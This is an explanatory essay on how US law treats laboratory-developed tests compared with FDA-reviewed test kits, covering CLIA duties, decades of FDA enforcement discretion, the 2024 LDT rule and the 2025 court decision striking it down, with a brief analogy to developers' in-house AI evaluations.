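# Laboratory-developed tests, regulated test kits and in-house AI evaluations

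## What is a laboratory-developed test, and how does it differ from a test kit?

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, validates and performs itself, without selling it to anyone else. A test kit is a diagnostic test that a manufacturer packages and sells to laboratories or patients. Both may measure the same substance in the same blood sample, but the United States regulates them differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence that a kit works before a company may sell it, unless that type of kit is exempt. In most cases, no federal agency reviews an LDT before the laboratory reports its first result. Laboratories, manufacturers and regulators have argued for decades over when the maker of a test may be the only one to vouch for it. The same question now arises for AI developers, who run many of the tests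 on their own models.

NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Laboratory Developed Tests* lists flu tests, vitamin D assays and drug tests as examples of LDTs, alongside tests for rare diseases. Under the FDA's definition, whether a test is an LDT depends on where it is designed and performed, not on its chemistry. A test that a university research laboratory designs and a hospital's clinical laboratory performs is not an LDT, even if the two share a campus. Nor is a test that a company develops in one laboratory and then transfers to sister laboratories with their own certificates. The guide predates March 2025, when a federal court held that LDTs are not "devices" within the FDA's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) lists the exact scope of the court's definition as an open question.

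Nobody knows how many LDTs there are. Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) estimated that about 3.3 billion diagnostic tests are run on human samples in the United States each year. That total includes both LDTs and FDA-reviewed tests, but Pew could not separate them because no agency keeps a central register and insurance claims do not distinguish between the two. Even experienced laboratory managers in Pew's survey were confused about what counts as an LDT.

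### What the FDA reviews

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests* (2014), the FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of a test and the quality of its design and manufacture. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the large federal health insurance programmes, regulate the laboratory and the testing process under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Both agencies' rules apply to a kit, the FDA's to the kit itself and CMS's to the laboratory that uses it. LDTs have in practice fallen mostly under CMS, because the FDA long exercised enforcement discretion, meaning it chose not to enforce requirements that it said applied. A 2024 rule would have ended that policy, but the 2025 ruling set the rule aside.

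The FDA sorts medical devices, including test kits, into three classes by risk. The risk of a diagnostic test lies mainly in what a doctor or patient may do because of a wrong result. Class I devices carry the lowest risk, and their makers must follow general controls such as registration, proper labelling and the reporting of adverse events. Most Class I devices need no premarket review (the FDA's examination of a device's evidence before sale). Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA adds special controls for each type, such as a performance standard or a particular kind of study. Class III devices carry the highest risks, which general and special controls are not enough to control.

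Three main routes lead through premarket review:

- 510(k) clearance takes its name from a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and most Class II devices that need review use it. The maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market.
- De Novo classification serves new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it places the device in Class I or II, and later makers can use it as their predicate.
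- Premarket approval is the usual route for Class III. The maker must supply enough scientific evidence, normally including clinical data, to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

"Cleared" and "approved" therefore mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The maker of a cleared kit has shown that it compares well with an earlier kit, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on how good the earlier kit was.

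### Analytical and clinical validity

A test can fall short in analytical validity or clinical validity, and much of the dispute over LDTs depends on the distinction. Analytical validity is how accurately and reliably a test measures the intended substance or feature. Clinical validity is how accurately and reliably the result indicates the disease or condition for which doctors use the test. Suppose a laboratory detects a gene variant in 99 of every 100 samples that contain it, but only 5 in 100 carriers ever develop the associated disease. The test has high analytical validity but low clinical validity, because a doctor who took a positive result as a forecast of illness would be wrong 95 times in 100.

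Laboratories describe analytical quality through performance specifications, which are stated values for accuracy, precision and similar properties. One of these is "analytical sensitivity", the smallest amount of a substance that a test can distinguish from none. The term misleads newcomers because doctors usually use "sensitivity" to mean the share of sick patients whom a test correctly identifies. A test that can detect very small amounts of a substance may still miss many sick people if the substance is absent from their blood.

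### What CLIA requires of a laboratory

CLIA regulates laboratories, and regulates tests only through the laboratories that perform them. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), require a laboratory that reports patient results to have a certificate, unless its state runs an approved programme at least as strict. The kind of certificate depends on how hard the laboratory's tests are to perform. The simplest tests, such as pregnancy tests, are "waived". Laboratories that perform only waived tests must follow the maker's instructions and are not routinely inspected, according to CMS's *CLIA Program and Medicare Laboratory Services* (2020). All other tests are of moderate or high complexity, and every LDT counts as high. Complexity describes the skill a test demands of the staff rather than its risk, and a difficult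 test may do little harm when its result is wrong.

The director of a high-complexity laboratory must be a physician or hold another doctorate. A physician qualifies through board certification in pathology, or through two years of directing or supervising such testing plus some coursework. Someone with another doctorate needs both board certification and supervisory experience. One person may direct at most five laboratories, must visit each at least once every six months, and remains responsible for any delegated duties.

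For quality control, laboratory staff run control materials, whose contents they already know, on each day of patient testing. They normally use two concentrations for a test that gives a number, and one positive and one negative control for a test that gives a yes or no. If the controls fail, the laboratory is not allowed to report patient results.

In proficiency testing, an approved programme sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades their answers, often against the average of all participants after removing outliers. A laboratory that misses the passing score for a substance in two consecutive rounds, or in two of three, counts as unsuccessful. Federal rules make proficiency testing compulsory only for a limited list of tests. For any other test, the eCFR requires only that the laboratory verify its own accuracy at least twice a year. New and rare tests are the most likely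 to be missing from the list, so the tests that laboratories have the least experience with are also likely to lack an outside comparison.

Inspectors visit about every two years. They come from a state agency working for CMS or from a private accrediting organization that CMS has approved. CMS re-inspects a sample of the accredited laboratories and calculates a "rate of disparity", the share in which its own inspectors found serious deficiencies that the accreditor had missed. In the regulation's hypothetical example, CMS inspects 200 laboratories and finds serious deficiencies in 60. The accreditor had missed the deficiencies in 38 of those, so the rate is 38 out of 200, or 19 percent. If a laboratory violates the rules, CMS can suspend, limit or revoke its certificate, or cancel its approval for Medicare payment.

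### Does CLIA cover clinical validity?

CMS wrote in its *Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs) Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) that its programme "does not address the clinical validity of any test". The FDA assesses clinical validity when it reviews a kit and, according to CMS, also examines analytical validity in greater depth. The timing also differs, since CMS's inspectors look at a laboratory's analytical validation during the routine two-yearly survey, after the laboratory has begun testing patients.

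Shuren and Hughes (2024) went further in *FDA and CMS Statement*, writing that CMS lacks the expertise to assure that tests work, while the FDA has it. Shuren headed the FDA's device centre, and Hughes was acting chief medical officer at CMS. Both were defending the FDA's proposed rule against the alternative of expanding CLIA, so they had a reason to describe CLIA narrowly. But the regulations largely support their view, because the performance characteristics named in them concern measurement and not disease.

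The rules leave some room for clinical judgment. The director must choose methods capable of the quality that patient care requires, and the laboratory must have a clinical consultant to advise on what results mean. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the guidance for inspectors, lets the director and the consultant decide whether a test's performance meets the needs of the laboratory's clients. For a test of a substance new to the field, the laboratory may document accuracy with research that links results to patients' symptoms. A conscientious laboratory will therefore consider clinical validity, but no federal reviewer has to agree with its judgment before the first patient gets a result.

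Not all of the laboratories' associations contest this reading, but they deny that it calls for FDA oversight. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry (AACC, 2021) concedes that CLIA does not require laboratories to establish clinical validity, but points to the private accrediting organizations to which many LDT laboratories subscribe. Accreditation is voluntary under CLIA, so any requirements an accreditor adds to the federal minimum bind only the laboratories that sign up. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) argues that pathologists, geneticists and other scientists with long training and board examinations are legally responsible for the accuracy of their tests, and that CLIA already gives CMS enough legal authority to deal with serious problems. CMS may have that authority, but the power to intervene does not ensure that a review takes place. The FDA also doubts that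 training is enough. CLSI, a body that writes standards for laboratories, reports the agency's complaint that some laboratories' submissions lacked sound clinical data for the intended use.

These answers depend partly on vocabulary. AMP calls the tests "procedures", and ACLA (2024), the trade association of commercial laboratories, calls them "laboratory developed testing services". If an LDT is something a professional does rather than something a factory makes, a law about devices fits it badly. Such a service can still be reviewed by outsiders. New York State's programme evaluates both the analytical and the clinical validity of LDTs, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Frequently Asked Questions about LDTs*.

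### One kit, two duties

A hypothetical case shows how little it takes to move from one regime to the other. A hospital buys an FDA-cleared kit that looks for a particular mutation in lung tumours. The label specifies biopsy tissue, and that is what the hospital uses. Under section 493.1253 of the CLIA rules, the hospital need only verify the maker's specifications, which means showing, before it reports any patient's result, that the kit performs comparably to the maker's claims when its own staff run it. They might test samples whose mutation status they already know, and repeat the tests on different days and with different operators. According to Ehrmeyer's *Part IV*, laboratories that ran unmodified kits of moderate complexity could accept the maker's figures without verifying them until CMS issued a new rule in 2003.

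Then the hospital's cancer doctors ask for the same test on blood, for patients too frail for a biopsy. The laboratory keeps the reagents and the instrument but tests plasma, the liquid part of blood, instead of tissue. CMS's guidance for inspectors lists a change of sample material as an example of a change in intended use, which counts as a modification if it could affect the test's performance. In its guidance on the 2024 rule, the FDA counted a laboratory's modified version of an authorized test as an LDT. The hospital is now the maker of a test and must establish the specifications itself.

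| Characteristic | Tissue, as labelled: verify | Plasma: establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the maker's figure, for example on samples of known status | Show correct results in plasma, against reference materials or a method of proven accuracy |
| Precision | Match the maker's figure in repeated tests across days, runs and operators | Run the same kind of repeats and set the figure |
| Reportable range | Confirm the maker's range with known low and high samples | Set the upper and lower limits |
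| Reference intervals (normal values) | Check that the maker's values suit the hospital's patients | Set values that suit them |
| Analytical sensitivity | No separate duty | Find the smallest amount distinguishable from a blank |
| Analytical specificity | No separate duty | Determine how far the test measures only its target, and document what interferes |
| Anything else the test needs in order to perform | No separate duty | Identify it and set a value |

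Plasma is most likely to cause problems with sensitivity and specificity, which the hospital could leave to the kit's maker while it used tissue. Tumour DNA in blood is scarce and mixed with a great deal of ordinary DNA, so a detection limit measured in tissue is a poor guide. Blood also contains its own interfering substances, and CMS mentions burst red cells, fats, anticoagulants and patients' medications. The hospital must document all this work and use it to set its own schedule of calibration and controls. If the kit was of moderate complexity, switching to plasma makes it a high-complexity test, with stricter rules on staff.

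Establishing a test's performance involves more tasks than verifying it, but perhaps the larger difference is who produces the performance figures. When the hospital verifies, it compares its own results with figures that somebody else produced and the FDA has reviewed, and it can fall short of them. When it establishes, it produces the figures itself. The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or accuracy, so the hospital's own director and clinical consultant decide whether the figures are good enough. The work in the right-hand column also does not settle the clinical question. Some tumours shed very little DNA into the blood, so a plasma test that measures accurately may still give a negative result for a patient whose tumour carries the mutation. CMS cautions that the maker's clinical data do not support such off-label use, but CLIA does not require the hospital to gather clinical data of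 its own.

Less obvious changes, such as a different incubation time, dilution or cutoff, can also turn a kit into an LDT if they could affect performance. The NIH guide lists modified kits among the most common LDTs. ACLA has suggested that any new legislation should let laboratories make minor changes without a further premarket review, which would require someone to decide which changes are minor.

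### The corresponding terms for AI

An AI evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities or behaviour by giving it tasks and scoring the results. An evaluator might ask a model to find security flaws in a piece of software and count how many it finds. In an in-house evaluation, the model's developer designs the tasks, runs them and interprets the scores. In an externally standardized evaluation, an outside body sets the tasks, the procedure and the scoring. In both, the model usually works inside a harness, the software that supplies it with prompts, tools and memory and collects its answers. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness. Developers report their evaluations in a system card, a document they usually publish when they release the model.

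## Why did the FDA leave in-house tests alone for decades?

In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress created the system of risk classes and premarket review that still applies to test kits. It also added "in vitro reagent" to the legal definition of a device ("in vitro" means outside the living body), so kits plainly came under the new law. The Amendments did not mention tests that laboratories make for their own use. The FDA reviewed kits and left in-house tests almost entirely alone.

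The FDA later said it had left in-house tests alone because of what they were like at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the brief in which government lawyers defended the FDA's 2024 rule, describes laboratories of the 1970s that made tests in small volumes for local patients. Staff worked by hand, using components that suppliers could legally sell for clinical use. Most of the tests either resembled standard, well-understood ones or met a local need. The people who ran and interpreted a test usually worked in the same hospital as the patient's doctor.

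The FDA and its lawyers gave this account in 2014 and 2024, when they were trying to show that circumstances had changed. It would be a sensible reason for a busy agency to focus elsewhere, but in guidance on a 1997 rule, the FDA wrote more plainly that it "was not actively involved" in regulating in-house tests. The FDA would have behaved in much the same way whether it had decided not to regulate these tests or had never considered the matter.

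### The "home brew" paragraph of 1992

In August 1992 the FDA circulated a draft guide for its enforcement staff, *Commercialization of Unapproved In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Labeled for Research and Investigation* (1992). Its main target was companies that sold unapproved kits labelled for research, which laboratories then used to diagnose patients. In one paragraph on the fourth page, the FDA noted that laboratories were making "home brew" products from components or from products already on the market, and wrote that these had to meet the same requirements as any unapproved device. Doctors had come to rely on certain unapproved products for cancer and other serious diseases, so the draft let the makers keep selling them for up to 30 months while gathering evidence, but it gave no grace period for home brews.

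A law firm that represented laboratories objected in October. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *Citizen Petition* (1992) argued that in-house tests were services outside the FDA's authority, and that CLIA already protected patients. The firm also doubted that the FDA could handle the work. The government expected between 3,000 and 9,000 extra applications under the new CLIA rules, most within two years, on top of about 1,000 in a normal year. It had already conceded that the FDA could hire and train only so many reviewers. The firm warned that if laboratories had to submit every home brew as well, useful kits would also reach patients later. It put the cost to laboratories at tens of millions of dollars. It also complained that the FDA had mailed the draft to a few people and allowed four weeks for comments, and argued that a change of this size required a formal rule.

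The FDA retreated quickly. According to the trade publication Medtech Insight, a second draft confined enforcement to home brews promoted for conditions with serious public health consequences, or whose results could lead to an irreversible medical decision. The FDA also hoped that inspectors from the agency now called CMS would check laboratories' compliance with FDA rules during their CLIA visits. It eventually withdrew the proposal but insisted that it could regulate home brews if it wished, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It rejected the petition in August 1998, almost six years after receiving it.

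### Was 1992 the first claim?

The FDA says it had claimed authority over laboratories' tests long before the home brew paragraph. The U.S. Department of Justice points first to 1973, when the FDA defined diagnostic products to include "systems" as well as reagents and instruments, with no exception for systems that laboratories make. Its stronger evidence is a set of 1977 FDA rules that required device makers to register but exempted clinical laboratories that mainly provide a service using devices already manufactured. The government reasoned that laboratories would not have needed this exemption if they could never be manufacturers.

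The 1992 petition had cited the same exemption as evidence that the FDA did not regulate laboratory services. The exemption's wording slightly favours the FDA, because a laboratory that builds its own test is not using a device someone else has already made. But Hyman, Phelps & McNamara also knew of no laboratory that had ever applied to market an in-house test, and of no case in which the FDA had told one to apply. According to Papagiannopoulos's chapter for the Food and Drug Law Institute, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the federal court that struck down the 2024 rule dated the FDA's first claim of authority over in-house tests to 1992. A careful lawyer could have inferred that claim by 1977, but the FDA stated it outright in 1992. The date matters because judges give more weight to an agency's reading of a law if the agency adopted it early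 and kept to it.

A case from 1991 complicates both accounts. The government seized items that a clinical laboratory was using in its HIV testing (*Clinical Reference Laboratory, Inc. v. Sullivan*, U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 1992). The FDA has since cited the court's finding that device law and CLIA may overlap. But the laboratory's complaint concerned the FDA's regulation of specimen containers. According to the 1992 petition, the FDA repeatedly declined during the case to say that it regulated in-house tests, although saying so would have answered one of the laboratory's main arguments.

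### Regulating the ingredients

In November 1997, the FDA issued a rule on analyte-specific reagents. These are chemicals that identify or measure one particular substance in a sample, and companies sold them to laboratories to use in home brews. The rule covered the reagents that companies sold, but not the tests that laboratories built with them or any reagents that laboratories made for their own use. If a test used the regulated reagents, the laboratory had to state on its report that the FDA had not cleared or approved the test. Guidance issued in 2003 let laboratories add that the FDA was not requiring premarket review.

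The rule improved control over a test's ingredients, but it could do little about a laboratory that combined good reagents badly or chose a poor cutoff between positive and negative results. In the text explaining the rule, the FDA repeated that laboratories developing tests were acting as device manufacturers under its jurisdiction, but it again chose not to use that jurisdiction.

Enforcement discretion of this kind is weaker than an exemption, under which a test's maker complies with the law. On the FDA's reading, a laboratory offering an unreviewed LDT was breaking the law and depended on the agency continuing not to enforce it. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected in 2006 that this reading made every academic medical centre and large hospital a violator. The FDA could still act against one laboratory while sparing the rest. *Regulation of Laboratory Developed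 Tests by FDA* (Shapiro, 2019) discusses a warning letter that the agency sent that year to a single laboratory, Inova Genomics. According to the government's 2024 brief, the discretion had never covered certain tests that screen donated blood, tests sold directly to consumers without meaningful involvement of a health professional, or tests for declared emergencies.

The arrangement let the FDA leave thousands of harmless tests alone without writing an exemption that it might later have to repeal. But laboratories hired staff and invested in equipment on the assumption that the arrangement would last, which made it harder to end each year.

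### How the tests changed

The field gradually moved away from the local, manual tests of the 1970s. In a letter to the Washington Legal Foundation, the FDA (2014) wrote that LDTs now relied heavily on complex instruments and on software that interpreted the results, and often used components that nobody could lawfully market for clinical use. It added that more and more of their makers were companies that offered a few complex, high-risk tests to the whole country from laboratories far from the patient, and that doctors used the results to choose treatments for common and life-threatening diseases. The laboratories' side accepted much of this description. In FDLI's *LDTs*, an article for the Food and Drug Law Institute, Jeffrey Gibbs, a lawyer at the firm behind the 1992 petition, agreed that the tests had changed materially in reach and complexity since 1997, but disputed the FDA's further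 claim that they were endangering patients.

The change also gave companies a reason to run tests in their own laboratories rather than sell them as kits. Suppose a company invents a test that predicts from a tumour sample whether chemotherapy will help. If it sells the test as a kit to 500 hospitals, the FDA will normally examine the evidence before the kit goes on the market. The company can avoid this premarket review by opening one certified laboratory and having the same hospitals send their samples there, even though the chemistry, the patients and the consequences of a wrong answer are the same.

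Kit makers complained that the burden was unequal. Laboratories kept offering LDTs for diseases that a reviewed kit already covered, so a company that had paid for clinical studies and waited for clearance could end up competing with a laboratory that had done neither. The lighter treatment also gave companies a reason to misuse the label, and some offered tests "as LDTs" that did not meet the FDA's definition. The FDA maintained that it had never meant its leniency to cover such tests, but because it was not checking tests offered as LDTs, it had little way of identifying them.

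The laboratories also had serious arguments. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank critical of the FDA's policy, notes that laboratories developed tests for HIV, SARS and H1N1 influenza long before FDA-approved tests existed. It sees the national reach that troubled the FDA as a benefit, because patients far from a specialist centre can use the same test as those nearby. A kit for a rare disease may have too few buyers to recover the cost of review, so an LDT may be the only test available. Some in-house tests later became standard care, including those for the BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

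Patients could therefore lose access to a test if regulation was too strict, or receive a false result that nobody outside the laboratory had a chance to catch if it was too loose. The FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, a page on the agency's website, lists faulty tests that could have led to the wrong treatment for heart disease or cancer, or to an incorrect diagnosis of autism. The agency's wording, "could have", does not establish that patients were injured.

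### Tests that doctors cannot check

In 2006 and 2007 the FDA tried to regulate the group of LDTs that differed most from the old ones, which it called in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays. These tests use a formula to combine many measurements into one result. A laboratory might measure the activity of 20 genes in a tumour, multiply each figure by a weight, add up the products and report that the cancer has a high risk of returning. A doctor can compare a patient's blood sugar concentration with the normal range, but cannot work out the cancer score independently, because its meaning depends on weights that the laboratory chose. According to the Congressional Research Service, this lack of transparency is part of the FDA's definition.

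The draft guidance was narrower than the 1992 paragraph and addressed the tests for which a doctor's own judgment offered the least protection, but it met the same objections. In September 2006 the Washington Legal Foundation petitioned the FDA to "cease and desist" from regulating LDTs as devices, or at least to go through formal rulemaking first. The FDA never finished the guidance. In June 2010 it announced that it was reconsidering its forbearance towards all LDTs, and in July it held a two-day public meeting on how to oversee them.

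Congress responded in 2012 by requiring the FDA to give it 60 days' notice before issuing any draft or final guidance on LDTs. The agency took this as a sign that Congress knew of its plans and accepted its authority, but the requirement is equally consistent with Congress wanting time to intervene.

### The framework of 2014

On 31 July 2014 the FDA (2014) notified Congress that it intended to publish a draft framework. On the same day it rejected the Washington Legal Foundation's petition, nearly eight years after receiving it. The draft, which appeared in October, sorted LDTs by risk. The FDA would leave some alone. For others, laboratories would only have to report adverse events and either notify the agency of the test or register and list it. The rest would also have to meet the FDA's rules on manufacturing quality and, where applicable, undergo premarket review, starting with the riskiest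 tests. The agency expected the whole process to take nine years.

Much of the opposition was to the FDA's use of guidance instead of a formal rule. A formal rule has to go through public notice and comment and binds those it covers, while guidance states how an agency intends to use its existing powers. The FDA argued that it had never exempted LDTs, so ending its forbearance would change only its enforcement priorities. Opponents cited *Syncor v. Shalala*, a 1997 appeals court decision. In that case, the FDA had said that pharmacies preparing certain radioactive drugs fell outside its drug rules, then reversed itself in a notice, and the court held that the reversal was new regulation. The FDA replied that it had never told laboratories they were outside the law. Its record supports that, but laboratories facing new duties after almost forty years could reasonably see little practical difference.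 RAPS's *Can FDA Regulate LDTs Through Guidance* summarizes the lawyer Gail Javitt's warning that proceeding by guidance would invite a lawsuit and might delay the policy. ACLA, the commercial laboratories' association, hired two prominent litigators.

Congress had also pressed the FDA to document the harm it attributed to LDTs. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee told the agency to suspend work on the guidance and to work with Congress on a law instead. That November the FDA postponed the final guidance indefinitely.

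The FDA's *Discussion Paper on Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2017) followed in January, after the agency had analysed more than 300 sets of comments. It offered a milder plan, which the FDA did not try to enforce. The agency would focus on new or significantly modified tests of high or moderate risk. It would mostly leave tests already in use alone unless public health required action, and would generally impose no requirements on several other groups, including tests for rare diseases. The plan addressed many of the laboratories' worries about cost and access, but it would have left most existing tests unreviewed.

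By this time the FDA had been saying for years that in-house tests were not simple, so simplicity could no longer explain why it left them alone. It had tried to extend its oversight in 1992, 2006 and 2014. Each time, opponents replied that it lacked the authority or was using the wrong procedure, and it stopped before a court could decide.

### The pandemic and the failed bills

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many laboratories misunderstood the policy and did not know that tests for a declared emergency needed the FDA's emergency authorization even if they were LDTs. To speed up testing, the FDA let certain laboratories start using their tests after notifying it, before it had authorized them. It later reported that some of those tests performed poorly.

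In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, withdrew the FDA's guidance and other informal statements on premarket review of LDTs and announced that the FDA could not require such review without a formal rule. In a memorandum, the department's lawyers went further and questioned whether the FDA had the authority at all. They described LDTs as laboratory services rather than "goods or commodities", much as the laboratories had in their 1992 petition. HHS reversed the policy in November 2021, under a new administration, although the law had not changed.

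Two bills introduced in 2020 would have settled the question in opposite ways. The VALID Act (Verifying Accurate Leading-edge IVCT Development) would have put kits and LDTs in a new legal category, "in vitro clinical tests", with the FDA in charge of both. That would have removed much of the advantage of calling a product a service. The VITAL Act (Verified Innovative Testing in American Laboratories) would have left LDTs solely to CMS under CLIA. Neither passed. The VALID Act's best chance came in 2022, when Congress had to renew the FDA's power to collect fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress left the LDT provisions out.

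Both sides have cited Congress's failure to act. The FDA argued in 2014 that Congress had accepted its reading of the device law by amending the law repeatedly without excluding LDTs. The laboratories argued in court that Congress had repeatedly declined to give the FDA power over LDTs. Inaction is weak evidence for either claim, because a bill can fail when most legislators want a change but cannot agree on which one. After the 2022 bill failed, the FDA stopped waiting for a statute and proposed a formal rule in October 2023.

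## What did the 2024 rule require, and why did a court strike it down?

On 6 May 2024, the FDA published its final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024). Section 809.3 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations already classed in vitro diagnostic products as devices, and the rule's only change to the regulations was to add the ten words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA said this made its position explicit, since in its view the law had never distinguished between device manufacturers. The accompanying policy mattered more to laboratories, because the FDA would phase out its enforcement discretion over four years for most LDTs and for tests that laboratories offered as LDTs although they did not meet the definition.

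The FDA expected the rule to affect about 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, plus about 10,013 new tests every year. Papagiannopoulos reports that the agency estimated a total cost of $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades, and conceded that laboratories might raise their prices and have less to spend on new tests. In the rule, the FDA's central estimates were $3.51 billion a year in benefits and $1.29 billion a year in costs, using a 7 percent discount rate, which gives less weight to money in later years.

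The estimated benefits ranged from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion a year, and the low end was less than the central estimate of costs. Most of the benefit would come from preventing the harm that faulty LDTs cause patients, so the estimate depended on how many tests were faulty and how much harm they did. AMP considered the FDA's evidence on that point poor.

### Five stages over four years

*Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024), the FDA's main brief in the lawsuit that followed, sets out five stages, counted from the rule's publication date.

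| Stage | Start | What the FDA would expect of laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2025 | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions (Part 803 of the FDA's regulations); report corrections and removals of tests (Part 806); keep files of complaints |
| 2 | May 2026 | Register with the FDA and list their tests; follow the rules on labelling and on investigational use; meet any requirement not covered by another stage |
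| 3 | May 2027 | Meet the remaining quality system requirements, such as controls on design and production |
| 4 | November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for premarket review |
| 5 | May 2028 | Submit moderate-risk and low-risk tests for premarket review, where the law requires it |

A laboratory that had submitted its application by the start of stage 4 or stage 5 could keep offering the test while the FDA reviewed the application. The order of the stages also made sense because the FDA knew little about the tests it was taking on. It would have started receiving reports of harm in the first year, and by the end of the second it would have had a central list of most LDTs, which the country still lacks. The FDA would therefore have known roughly which tests existed, and which had caused trouble, well before the first applications were due.

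### Tests the FDA planned to leave alone

The FDA did not intend to apply all these requirements to every test. It announced several exceptions:

- For existing tests, which laboratories had already put on the market when the FDA issued the rule, it would not enforce premarket review or most of the quality system requirements, provided that the laboratory left the test unchanged or modified it only in limited ways.
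- It would give the same treatment to tests for unmet needs, if a laboratory within a healthcare system made and ran the test for patients of that system.
- For tests that New York State's review programme had approved, it would not enforce premarket review.
- For "1976-type" tests it would enforce nothing. Specialist staff had to perform these tests by hand, with components that suppliers could legally sell for clinical use, and a single laboratory had to design, make and use them.

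The FDA also planned not to enforce any of the requirements for certain tissue-matching tests used in transplants, tests used only in law enforcement, and tests that military and veterans' hospitals make for their own patients.

For the hospital that adapted a lung-tumour kit for use on blood plasma, the exceptions would have depended on when it began offering the test. If it had begun before the rule came out, it would have had to list the test, label it properly and report any serious harm, but the FDA would not have reviewed the evidence behind it. If it had begun later, it could still have avoided premarket review by obtaining New York's approval or by showing that the test filled an unmet need among its own patients. Otherwise the FDA would normally have reviewed whether plasma results reliably reflect the tumour, which CLIA leaves to the hospital's judgment.

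The exception for existing tests was by far the largest, and the FDA added it after laboratories and others warned that the proposed rule would disrupt tests that patients relied on. But it meant that a poor test from 2023 could have stayed in use for years without review, while a laboratory that developed a better one in 2025 would have had to pay for an application. The FDA wrote in its second brief, *Defendants' Combined Summary Judgment Reply* (2024), that it had weighed protecting laboratories' expectations against acting on bad tests.

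The exceptions, like the old policy, were only enforcement discretion, so the FDA could revise them or act against an unreviewed test at any time. AMP cited the exceptions against the rule, arguing that the FDA should have reconsidered its reading of the device law when it found that it had to leave so many tests alone. The objection has some force, although agencies often set priorities under laws whose scope nobody disputes.

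### Is a laboratory's test a device?

ACLA sued on 29 May 2024, 23 days after publication, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. AMP sued in August, and Judge Sean D. Jordan handled the two cases together. A company that runs infectious disease laboratories and an individual pathologist joined as plaintiffs. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision on the law without a trial. Jordan ruled for the plaintiffs on 31 March 2025.

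The case depended on how the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device. The definition lists instruments, apparatus, implements, machines, contrivances, implants and in vitro reagents, and ends with any "other similar or related article". Jordan reasoned that every item on the list is a physical object and that "article" therefore refers to physical objects too. He described LDTs as services that trained professionals perform at the request of a patient's doctor, and concluded that they could not be devices because services are not physical objects.

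The FDA did not accept that devices must be tangible, but told the court that it didn't need to decide the point because the rule concerned only physical things, namely the reagents, instruments and other articles that together produce a test result. The agency called this combination an "IVD test system" (IVD means in vitro diagnostic) and argued that it fits the ordinary meaning of "apparatus", a set of equipment for a particular purpose. The FDA also relied on *United States v. Bacto-Unidisk*, a 1969 decision about discs that laboratories used to choose antibiotics, in which the Supreme Court read the Act as broadly as its literal words allow.

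Jordan's point about tangible objects is sound but not enough to decide the case, because nobody disputes that laboratories use physical reagents and machines. The dispute is over whether a laboratory that combines them according to its own design has made another object, distinct from the reagents and machines themselves.

According to Papagiannopoulos, Jordan faulted the FDA for using its own term, "IVD test system", to cover both a packaged product, such as a COVID-19 test kit, and a collection of tools that laboratory staff bring together temporarily to provide a service. He wrote that an agency cannot escape the ordinary meaning of a statute by writing its own definitions.

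He was right that the FDA's definition cannot enlarge the statute, but the agency had also given a reason to treat the combination as a single thing. For every patient, staff follow written specifications and step-by-step instructions that the laboratory fixed in advance, and the result comes from the whole procedure rather than any one component. Under FDA rules dating from 1977, a company that writes the specifications for a device and markets it counts as the manufacturer, even if another company assembles the device.

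According to the FDA, a gene sequencer that a laboratory uses for a dozen different tests is part of a dozen devices. The agency could point to an existing rule for kits. Since 1973 it had treated a kit as a single product even when the buyer had to supply some of the materials or use a general-purpose instrument.

The FDA warned that the laboratories' position would let it regulate every component of a test but not the test itself, which it called absurd. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the FDA regulates scalpels and sutures without regulating operations. From 1997 it had also regulated the reagents that companies sold to laboratories while leaving the finished tests alone. The FDA had chosen that arrangement, but it was evidently workable.

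### The business model

The laboratories also pointed to other parts of the statute. Device makers must put certain information on the product's container, and some duties apply only to devices in "commercial distribution". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the laboratories in court, added that the FDA can order a maker to refund a device's purchase price. A laboratory that sells results doesn't package a device, ship it to the customer or charge for it, so these provisions suggest that Congress had goods in mind.

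The FDA answered that a provision does not apply to a device it does not fit. The statute requires a label on the container only if the device comes in a package, and a separate provision covers custom devices that are not mass-produced. On commercial distribution, the agency argued that a laboratory puts a test on the market when it sells the public the use of it. It cited a 1975 Senate committee report as evidence that Congress had meant to cover devices offered as diagnostic services.

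Both readings of "commercial distribution" are possible, but the laboratories' is more natural, since people rarely speak of distributing something that never leaves the building. The FDA had the stronger argument on the broader point, because Jordan's reading preserves the incentive for companies to sell results instead of kits. However, that incentive does not prove that the statute is broad enough to remove it, and a judge may consider it a matter for Congress.

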